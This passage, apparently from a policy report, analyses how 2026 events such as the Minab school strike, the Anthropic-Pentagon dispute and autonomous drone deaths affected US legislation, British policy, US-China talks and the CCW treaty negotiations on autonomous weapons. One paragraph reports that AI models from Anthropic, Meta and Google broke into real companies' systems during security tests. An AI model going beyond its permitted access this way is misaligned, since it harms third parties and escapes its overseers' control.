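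The Minab strike fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than the reported drone attack in Libya did. It was sudden, it happened at a named place, and most of the dead were children. The public also quickly connected it with AI. Livingstone's article, published on 24 March, linked the strike to the Pentagon's targeting software. If a shocking event were enough to make a government restrain its own forces, this strike should have done so.

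### The Pentagon keeps Maven

Instead, the Pentagon decided that same month to make Maven a lasting programme. From its point of view, it had good reasons. Reports credited AI-enabled target selection with letting American forces hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time, and giving up that advantage in the middle of a war would have carried its own risks. Even Cole and Wilkinson, who want stronger safeguards, accept that such systems speed up decisions and free people for more complex work. The department could also say that the cause of the error at Minab was unproven, though it could settle that question itself by publishing its investigation.

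Critics see the speed as the danger. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who sees only a building's coordinates and the label "naval facility" can approve or reject the target, but can't check whether the label is right without a recent photograph and time to study it.

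The hearing put the subject on Congress's official agenda, but it came more than six months after the strike. By then the House had passed its version of the annual defence act and the Senate committee had finished its own. The witnesses could still hope to influence the negotiators who had to combine the two texts.

### What members of Congress proposed

The National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year, sets policy and authorises spending for most of the Pentagon's activities. Members who want to regulate the armed forces usually try to get their proposals into it, because a separate bill has much less chance of a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the documents supporting the president's budget request date from 3 April, and work on the bill began in the House on 26 May.

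This timetable explains why the AI bills appeared when they did. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced hers on 2 June. Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced theirs on 8 June, two days before the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft, and Adam Schiff's bill is also dated 8 June. Senators reacting only to Minab or to the Anthropic dispute could have introduced bills in March. The sponsors may well have started writing then, but they would probably have aimed for June whatever had happened.

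| Proposal | What it would do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Require human judgement, supervision and testing for autonomous weapons and military AI | The Senate committee adopted most of it |
| Kelly and Subramanyam | Keep humans ultimately responsible for lethal force | The Senate committee adopted substantial parts |
| Kelly and Cotton | Make the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential combat skills | The Senate committee adopted it |
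| Gillibrand | Ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons | The Senate committee left the ban out |
| Schiff | Set safety requirements for autonomous weapons | Remained a separate bill |
| Slotkin | Regulate autonomous weapons and military AI | Remained a separate bill |
| House committee's text | Tell the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous and AI systems | Went into the House committee's draft act |

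None of these proposals was law on 8 December.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate committee's text, which would turn several Pentagon policies into legal duties. The text repeats the 2012 directive's vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but adds specific requirements. People must be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system must record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

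Schiff's bill defines autonomous weapons more broadly than most of the proposals in Geneva. The text on file with the U.S. Congress covers a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Because of the "or", a weapon that identified targets and then waited for a person's order would also qualify.

Liang, who writes for the Arms Control Association, attributes the wave of bills to growing unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, which Liang says include Hegseth's order and the treatment of Anthropic. Liang does not mention Minab or quote any of the sponsors on their motives. Comparing the bills' contents with what each event exposed may give some indication of those motives.

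Several Democratic senators included protections against domestic surveillance in their bills. The missile strike in Iran gave them no reason to do so, but Anthropic had refused to allow its technology to be used for that purpose. The attention to fully autonomous weapons also matches Anthropic's terms. The records of target selection and the repository of failures would be the most useful provisions after a strike like the one at Minab, though any safety engineer might have recommended them anyway. None of the provisions Liang describes specifically addresses how old the information in a target file is. On this evidence, the dispute shaped the bills more than the strike did.

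Some of the provisions predate both events. In 2023, members of both parties had tried to ban AI from nuclear launch decisions, and the review of autonomous weapons that the Senate text would write into law comes from the Pentagon's directive. As with Chernobyl, the proposals were ready before the crisis, and legislators were turning existing guidelines into obligations.

Wider politics is another explanation. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after disagreements about the Iran war and what some legislators regard as politically motivated dismissals of senior officers. On this reading, the war would have influenced the AI provisions by damaging trust between Congress and the Pentagon, whether or not a software error had occurred. Most of the members who introduced the AI bills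 were Democrats, as one would expect of an opposition party. But party conflict cannot fully explain the provisions, because the Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted the Coons-Reed text into its draft.

It helped that Republicans had to give up little to support the text. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. According to Liang, its draft also required a new military command for robots and autonomous systems, though the Senate Armed Services Committee says in its summary that the bill permits one. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to make sure that systems work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, yet the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress gave the office the duty without the money, much of the new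 testing would not happen.

### A final text, but no law yet

The House committee's draft left more to the Pentagon. It combined the instruction to update the policy on autonomy with a section on deploying AI models rapidly (House Armed Services Committee). The House passed its act on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate committee's leaders published a text that negotiators had based on the House's act and the Senate committee's draft (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

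They did not say whether the Senate's rules on human judgement had survived. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a one-page summary, lists autonomous systems among the technologies that the act will speed up and mentions no safeguards for AI. One page has to leave out nearly everything in a bill this large, so the omission is weak evidence either way. The bill's sections on buying and developing equipment treat autonomy mostly as something to acquire. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on operational autonomy for uncrewed ships and another on standards for autonomous defences against small drones.

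Outside groups had pressed Congress for more. In July, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) welcomed Congress's steps but argued that important gaps remained in protecting civilians. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress asked for "robust guardrails" in the act to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations.

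The president changed policy without waiting for Congress. On 5 June, the day the House committee approved its draft, Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, ordering the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. A ten-year deadline explains the 2023 revision but not this one, since the next was not due until 2033. The decision is consistent with Hegseth's order in January, seven weeks before the attack on Minab, in which he implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. The rewrite could tighten the directive or loosen it.

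### Britain invests and experts ask for safeguards

The British government moved in the same direction as the Pentagon, though it had no comparable dispute with a supplier to draw public attention to the subject. Cole and Wilkinson describe a Defence Investment Plan that allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. NATO members have also promised to raise core defence spending to 3.5 percent of GDP by 2035, with another 1.5 percent for related purposes, and many officials expect AI to help them get more out of that money.

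Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement with Ukraine on 24 August, on his first trip abroad in office. It gives the British armed forces access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where they can train their systems on battlefield data. Britain is the first foreign partner to get this access, and offers its own AI industry and research in return. On 22 September Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, which is meant to help the two countries' forces work together.

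In July a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had lacked such a case for years. The New York Times published the story on the day Burnham signed the Ukrainian agreement, too late to affect it. The American partnership followed a month later, so the news did not noticeably slow the government down. For a country that regards Russia as its main threat, an autonomous Russian drone is also a reason to learn from Ukraine as fast as possible.

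Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing, openness about how the armed forces deploy AI, and a larger British role in international rules, rather than a halt. Without these measures, they argue, rapid investment may undermine the security it is meant to provide. They also point to Britain's reliance on American technology, a risk the United States does not face. Some British politicians worry about a "kill switch" that would let the United States disable the technology, or about depending on an ally they no longer trust. This concern about sovereignty could lead to stricter testing, since a buyer who distrusts a supplier has a reason to examine the product. It could equally lead the government to spend more on British weapons with the same dangers.

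### Does fear of AI lead to restraint?

Campaigners have often assumed that people who fear AI will want to keep it out of the armed forces. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, tested this with a survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Ipsos ran the survey online in January 2026, before the war on Iran.

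Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Three were non-lethal and three lethal, and each group ranged from decision support to full autonomy.

| | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying possible targets for air strikes |
| Human decides on AI's suggestions | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat |
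| Full autonomy | Drones that disrupt enemy communications | A system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones and fell as automation increased. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in all nine countries, but people did not otherwise distinguish very sharply between the uses. People who thought AI benefits society were the most likely to support military AI in general, followed by those with hawkish views on the use of force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions affected views of the fully autonomous lethal system much more than views of the other uses.

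This helps explain why Minab put less pressure on governments than one might expect from its death toll. The item about identifying targets for air strikes nearly describes Maven, and it is not the one use that the public clearly singles out. Someone who opposes "killer robots" may not strongly object to software that suggests a building as a target to an officer.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest this reflects strategic necessity, since someone who thinks a technology is dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does. Some of their other results fit this explanation. In Europe, for instance, people who distrusted Russia were more likely to support military AI.

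The survey was taken at one moment, so it cannot show that fear causes support, and there are at least three other reasons for caution. The questions about risk covered unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence, but not fear of a mistaken air strike. The statistical model also held moral opposition to lethal autonomy constant. Some of the people most afraid of AI probably hold that view too, so the model would have attributed part of their resistance to moral opposition instead of fear. Some respondents also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which can make unrelated opinions seem correlated.

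The survey still casts doubt on the idea that fear alone produces restraint. A campaign that makes people more afraid of AI in general may gain nothing, and could help those who want to arm faster. Requiring a person to decide before anyone is killed has broader support, consistent with Rosert and Sauer's advice to argue from human control. The survey also leaves out Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, where the fear of falling behind a rival may be most intense. The researchers asked only in January, so their results can't show whether Minab or the Anthropic dispute changed any minds.

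### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are a test of the same idea between governments, since each has reason to fear the other's AI. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November.

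Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ on what the two sides agreed about AI. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went furthest, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

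On the five-level scale, the September announcement put AI on an official agenda. If Treasury Secretary Bessent's description was accurate, the leaders then agreed on a principle in Shenzhen, but they produced no text, and the only record is his recollection of what they said. The commitment Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but the White House published it, so a later official could quote it to a Chinese counterpart.

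Neither government has publicly linked the talks to Minab, and the war seems an unlikely cause. China was not fighting in Iran, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have protected the school. Accidents with civilian AI are a more plausible influence on the September announcement. Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, as reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026). If such a model entered a Chinese network by mistake, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and an incident channel would help the two governments clear up the mistake. The 1963 hotline served a similar purpose. But the timing is the only evidence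 for this link, and the two countries had already held official talks on AI in 2024, before any of these accidents.

Rivalry probably explains both the talks and the lack of an agreed text. Each government wants to know what the other is building and to avoid a war neither intends, but neither wants to sign anything that would slow its own programme. Direct talks with China also suited the Trump administration, which preferred to discuss AI outside the UN. The November date was chosen because China was hosting that year's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

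The principle Bessent described would also require little of either army. A human must be involved, and according to Amodei, a human makes the final decision when American forces use Maven. A written version would have to specify what that person must know and how long they must have to decide. The Pentagon has not disclosed those details about Minab.

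## The diplomatic meetings of 2026: did attention become commitments?

When the war in Iran began, one of the year's main meetings on military AI had already taken place and the dates of the others had been set. That first meeting, the third REAIM summit, was held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed the final declaration, "Pathways to Action", on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

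### Fewer signatures in A Coruña

| Summit | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 63 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

More governments signed the declaration after the summit. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, counted 40 signatories on 26 February, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. That is still 12 fewer than in The Hague and 18 fewer than in Seoul, and the gap is larger if the earlier totals leave out any late signatures. At most about five governments signed after the war began on 28 February, so the war did little to revive interest in the declaration.

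Signing committed a government to very little. The 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, thorough testing and training. Governments would share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security". The previous September, a global commission that the Dutch had announced in 2023 had recommended more, including a binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and a permanent forum for dialogue, but RSIS found neither in the declaration.

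Several attendees told reporters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. RSIS mentions the fear, in the weeks before the summit, that the United States might annex Greenland. The list of signatories only partly supports this explanation. Twenty-two of the EU's 27 members signed, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia did not. The first four border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they had good reason not to take sides in a transatlantic quarrel. They had also stopped supporting the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024. But Finland, Romania and Ukraine signed, and they are just as exposed to Russia. The quarrel also does little to explain why only three Latin American and four African governments signed.

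The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which two players would both do better if both held back, but neither does because each fears being the only one. He thought the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on using it responsibly. The dilemma explains why governments avoid binding limits. It explains less well why they would refuse a voluntary text with an exemption for national security, since a government that signed alone would have given up almost nothing.

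Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Dawn that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even voluntary ones. The delay may also have mattered. The summit was due in the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks momentum was lost in the meantime. RSIS rejects some observers' suggestion that the General Assembly's new work on military AI had drawn governments away from the REAIM summits. Its reason is that the Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, also sponsored the Assembly's resolutions.

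The American refusal is simpler to explain, because the administration had changed. The United States had endorsed both earlier documents under President Biden, but two months before A Coruña the new administration voted against the UN resolutions on the subject. It said at the time that it still welcomed discussions outside the UN. REAIM is outside the UN and its declaration is not binding, so the administration evidently objected to more than the choice of forum.

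### The first week of the war in Geneva

The GGE on autonomous weapons opened its session on Monday 2 March, two days after the first strikes on Iran. The CCW's parties had chosen the date at their annual meeting the previous November, along with the dates of the group's last session and the review conference. That meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

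When the session began, over 40 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the "rolling text", a draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. By that Friday, over 70 had said so (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). At first sight, this is the year's best evidence that a war pushed governments towards a treaty.

The history of the statement suggests otherwise. A group of states first made it at the GGE's session in September 2025. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined on 12 November, bringing the total to 46, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). The campaign was already urging others to follow. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair was also pressing delegations before the war. He told them he hoped to finish the text and send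 it to the November conference, and urged them not to introduce new ideas. The March session was the second-to-last under the group's mandate, so governments that wanted negotiations had few chances left to say so.

Varella mentions "a group of African states" among the new supporters but does not list them, give their reasons or say when they agreed on their position. Three African governments had joined in November, so recruitment on the continent had begun well before the war. Diplomats also normally need time to consult their capitals before agreeing on a joint position, and two days over a weekend would have been very short. Most of the new supporters would probably have come forward that week even without the war. A dated draft of the African statement would settle the question.

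The number of states did not clearly rise after March, which also counts against the war as the main cause. By late March the press had linked the school strike in Minab to AI targeting. Yet in August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) still put the number at "over 70", 66 of them parties to the CCW. If shock at the war had been driving the increase, one might expect the number to have kept rising. The comparison is rough, because "over 70" could hide a few additions and the GGE held no formal session between March and the end of August.

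People were certainly thinking about the war and the Anthropic dispute. Varella, who works for a disarmament organisation, cites both as reasons why a treaty was urgent and as the background to an argument over wording. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. But American diplomats had objected to the word "control" for years, and the Pentagon had deleted several references to it from its own directive in 2023. The events of early 2026 therefore did not create the delegation's position, though they may have made it firmer.

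Other delegations thought the American phrase would not protect civilians enough. Opponents of the term "human control" argued that it does not appear in the existing laws of war. Pakistan replied that this was the wrong test, and that the group should ask whether its safeguards could meet the problems of this century. Belgium warned against a "consensus spree", in which delegates kept deleting disputed paragraphs until everyone could accept the text.

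### The text agreed in September

Belgium's warning described the last session fairly well. The GGE met from 31 August to 4 September, a week after the first report of civilians killed by a fully autonomous drone in Ukraine. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that on the final day diplomats still doubted there would be an agreement, because of American and Russian opposition. The group did adopt a report by consensus. In October, Løvold (2026) wrote in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that American and Russian diplomats had deleted or diluted provisions that most delegations supported.

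The governments described the result to one another the following week, at a meeting to prepare the review conference. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* lets readers compare what they thought they had gained and lost.

In den Bosch called the text "a monumental result". For the first time, the group had agreed how to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system. It had also agreed that complying with the law requires human judgement and control, and had set out measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. The American delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement, as well as the description of the weapons, which had "long eluded us". The United States had therefore accepted the word "control" in some form, six months after refusing "human control". This was probably the treaty supporters' main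 gain from the session.

Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had demanded basic last-minute changes to a text the group had worked on for three years. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should exercise judgement and control, and of any mention of ethics. France listed other gaps: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission settings, technical standards for testing, and accountability in practice.

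These omissions weaken the text where an army would most need instructions. An officer can agree that a weapon must remain under human control without knowing whether that means watching a screen, approving each target or setting a boundary on a map. The September report counts as an agreed text on the five-level scale and is more specific than the eleven principles of 2019, but it is not binding. The group did not recommend negotiating a treaty. It asked the review conference only to endorse the text and to decide, by consensus, how the work should continue.

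### What each side wanted from the review conference

Russia told the September meeting that its position was unchanged. It held that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, and that nobody had given a convincing reason for further restrictions. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take, and it wanted the next mandate to keep the GGE as a forum for discussion.

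The American delegate said the group needed more sessions a year, probably over several years, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. States could meanwhile exchange information voluntarily on how they apply the law. At the conference in November, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc.

These positions are reasonable in some respects. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians whatever the weapon, so no army may use an autonomous weapon indiscriminately even without a new treaty. Detailed rules written in 2027 might also suit the machines of 2035 badly. But the American statement weakens the claim that existing law is enough. In it, the United States named two questions that the group had not had time to answer: how existing rules apply to these weapons, and when an army must review a system again after modifying it. If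 governments could not settle these questions in 30 days of formal meetings over three years, commanders cannot simply find the answers in current law. The United States could reply that governments can clarify the law without a treaty. That would leave each army free to adopt its own interpretation, which Austria said it wanted to avoid.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a joint proposal for a protocol. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by that year's annual meeting. They proposed no specific prohibitions and would have built on the text agreed in September. The Associated Press (2026) quoted the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Austria had argued that another discussion mandate would not resolve anything the GGE had left open. The ICRC also wanted binding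 rules within a year.

A year would have been little time to agree on a text with so many gaps, although governments agreed on the landmine treaty about as quickly. States that opposed that treaty could stay away from the final negotiations, whereas in the CCW the seven would have had to persuade Russia and the United States in the same 25 days.

Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, offered a compromise on 23 October. His draft mandate provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a "draft protocol". Closed consultations began five days later, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

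### A large majority for something less than a treaty

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee passed a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no.

Of the states taking part, 92 percent voted yes, which is within the narrow range of every vote on the subject since 2023. Eight months of war in Iran, the school strike and the deaths in Ukraine had no visible effect on the result. But the 2026 text was somewhat stronger. Governments asked the CCW to move to negotiations, whereas the year before they had asked it to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". Keeping the same majority for a firmer request is a modest advance, and the end of the GGE's mandate adequately explains why the request was firmer.

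The resolution also did not specify a binding instrument, which made it easier to support. In other counts from the same months, support fell as the commitment became more definite.

| What governments supported | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Negotiations on an instrument of unspecified legal force (First Committee, October) | 163 |
| A legally binding instrument, in principle (campaign's running count) | 130 |
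| Negotiating a binding instrument, or being open to it (midway through the review conference) | 98 |
| Negotiating on the basis of the GGE's draft (August) | Over 70 |
| A one-year deadline for a protocol (review conference) | About 12 |

The figures are not strictly comparable. More states vote in New York than attend a conference in Geneva, and Stop Killer Robots, which keeps the running count, wants a treaty. Even so, far fewer governments were prepared to insist on a treaty soon than the votes in New York suggest.

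Other countries besides Russia and the United States resisted binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that these included Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, Stanciuc reports. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany favoured an "international instrument" over a binding protocol. China said little in September beyond supporting the development of rules within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to all.

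Public attention was about as high as it had ever been. Pope Leo XIV and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for rules in the days around the conference. In late August Guterres and the ICRC's president renewed their 2023 joint appeal. A poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found that 94 percent of British respondents supported one, but the British government was among those resisting binding rules.

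### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The first dispute was about the European Union, an observer in the CCW that had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 12 and 13 November, Russia refused to let two smaller CCW meetings adopt their agendas unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Russia also wanted the observers' session to stop if any state complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). The United States also objected to the conditions.

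When the review conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda again, and the delegates met informally all week. According to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the conference ended without formally adopting its agenda or rules of procedure (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Rauf added that many delegations see the EU as hypocritical because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza and the attacks on Iran. The clearest effect of any war on the conference was therefore to obstruct it. The invasion of Ukraine led to the EU's speeches, which gave Russia a reason, or a pretext, to hold up the proceedings.

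Delegates still discussed the mandate behind closed doors. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traced how the wording changed.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded all its main provisions. Someone had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
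3. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law. Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was.
4. During the night the supporters of a treaty accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol". Then they gave up the presumption.
5. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
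6. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases in the two o'clock draft, and its head of delegation is said to have insisted that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to any negotiations. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, and some of these details come from unnamed delegates. But Rauf independently describes the replacement of "negotiate" and says Russia insisted on removing the words on prohibitions. The United States had less need to contest the final wording because the earlier concessions had already removed the promise of a binding protocol.

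According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the supporters of a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. That fear was realistic, since the GGE's mandate was ending and without a new decision the CCW would have had no group working on the subject. It also helped Russia, which could wait until the early hours knowing that the others wanted an agreement more than it did.

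### What governments agreed to do by 2028

Under the new mandate, the GGE will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The parties put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. According to Jurist, the group will draft the provisions and then recommend one or the other.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although she admitted that it could be viewed positively or negatively. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and his foreign ministry defended it as a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

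The old mandate gives some support to this view. It required the group to produce only elements of an instrument and left the instrument's legal nature open (United Nations, 2025). The group now has to produce the instrument itself by a fixed date, and it has an agreed description of the weapons to start from. Russia, which said in September that it saw no need for new restrictions, has accepted that there will be a document of some kind.

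But the instrument's legal force is as undecided as it was in 2023, and any party can still block the result. The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for binding rules. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

The change of verb probably mattered less than the headlines suggested, because even if the parties had agreed to "negotiate" a protocol, Russia or the United States could still have refused to adopt it in 2028. Losing the other words was more serious. Schialer's draft would have named a protocol as the goal, and the two o'clock version would have required the text to prohibit or restrict something. Without that wording, a state can now propose a voluntary guide to existing law and stay within the mandate.

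The November decision keeps the issue on an official agenda, the second of the five levels, where it has been since 2013. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, so the US military was reorganising faster than the diplomacy was progressing.

### Ways around the veto

Article 8 of the CCW allows negotiations to start without consensus. A state can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority agrees, a negotiating conference takes place that is open to every state, including those outside the treaty. By August, 66 of the 128 parties, one more than a majority requires, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. Panama told the September meeting that the Article 8 option was worth exploring.

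The majority would be lost if two of the 66 states defected, and there are reasons they could. The 66 said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of a draft that the GGE later cut back, and some may have meant only negotiations that included the major military powers. Russia and the United States could also attend an Article 8 conference and demand that it decide by consensus.

Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. The day before the conference opened, Løvold reported that Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had called on Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process". Norway had led such a process on cluster munitions, but the accounts of November 2026 mention no government that has announced one for autonomous weapons. Rauf told Deen that the most committed states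 are increasingly prepared to act elsewhere if the CCW stays blocked, but that their decision will depend on what the GGE produces in 2027 and 2028.

Some governments that want a treaty want to negotiate it within the convention. In September, South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the work elsewhere, because splitting it between forums could deepen the divisions. India and South Korea, which are less enthusiastic about binding rules, made similar arguments. A treaty without the main producers of autonomous weapons would not bind them, and it would lack the pressure from victims and aid workers that helped to stigmatise cluster munitions. Supporters of such a treaty would answer that waiting for those producers has already taken 13 years.

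The new mandate also gives undecided governments a reason to wait, as the previous one did. They can put off work in other forums until 2028, and Guterres, one of the best-known advocates of a treaty, leaves office at the end of 2026.
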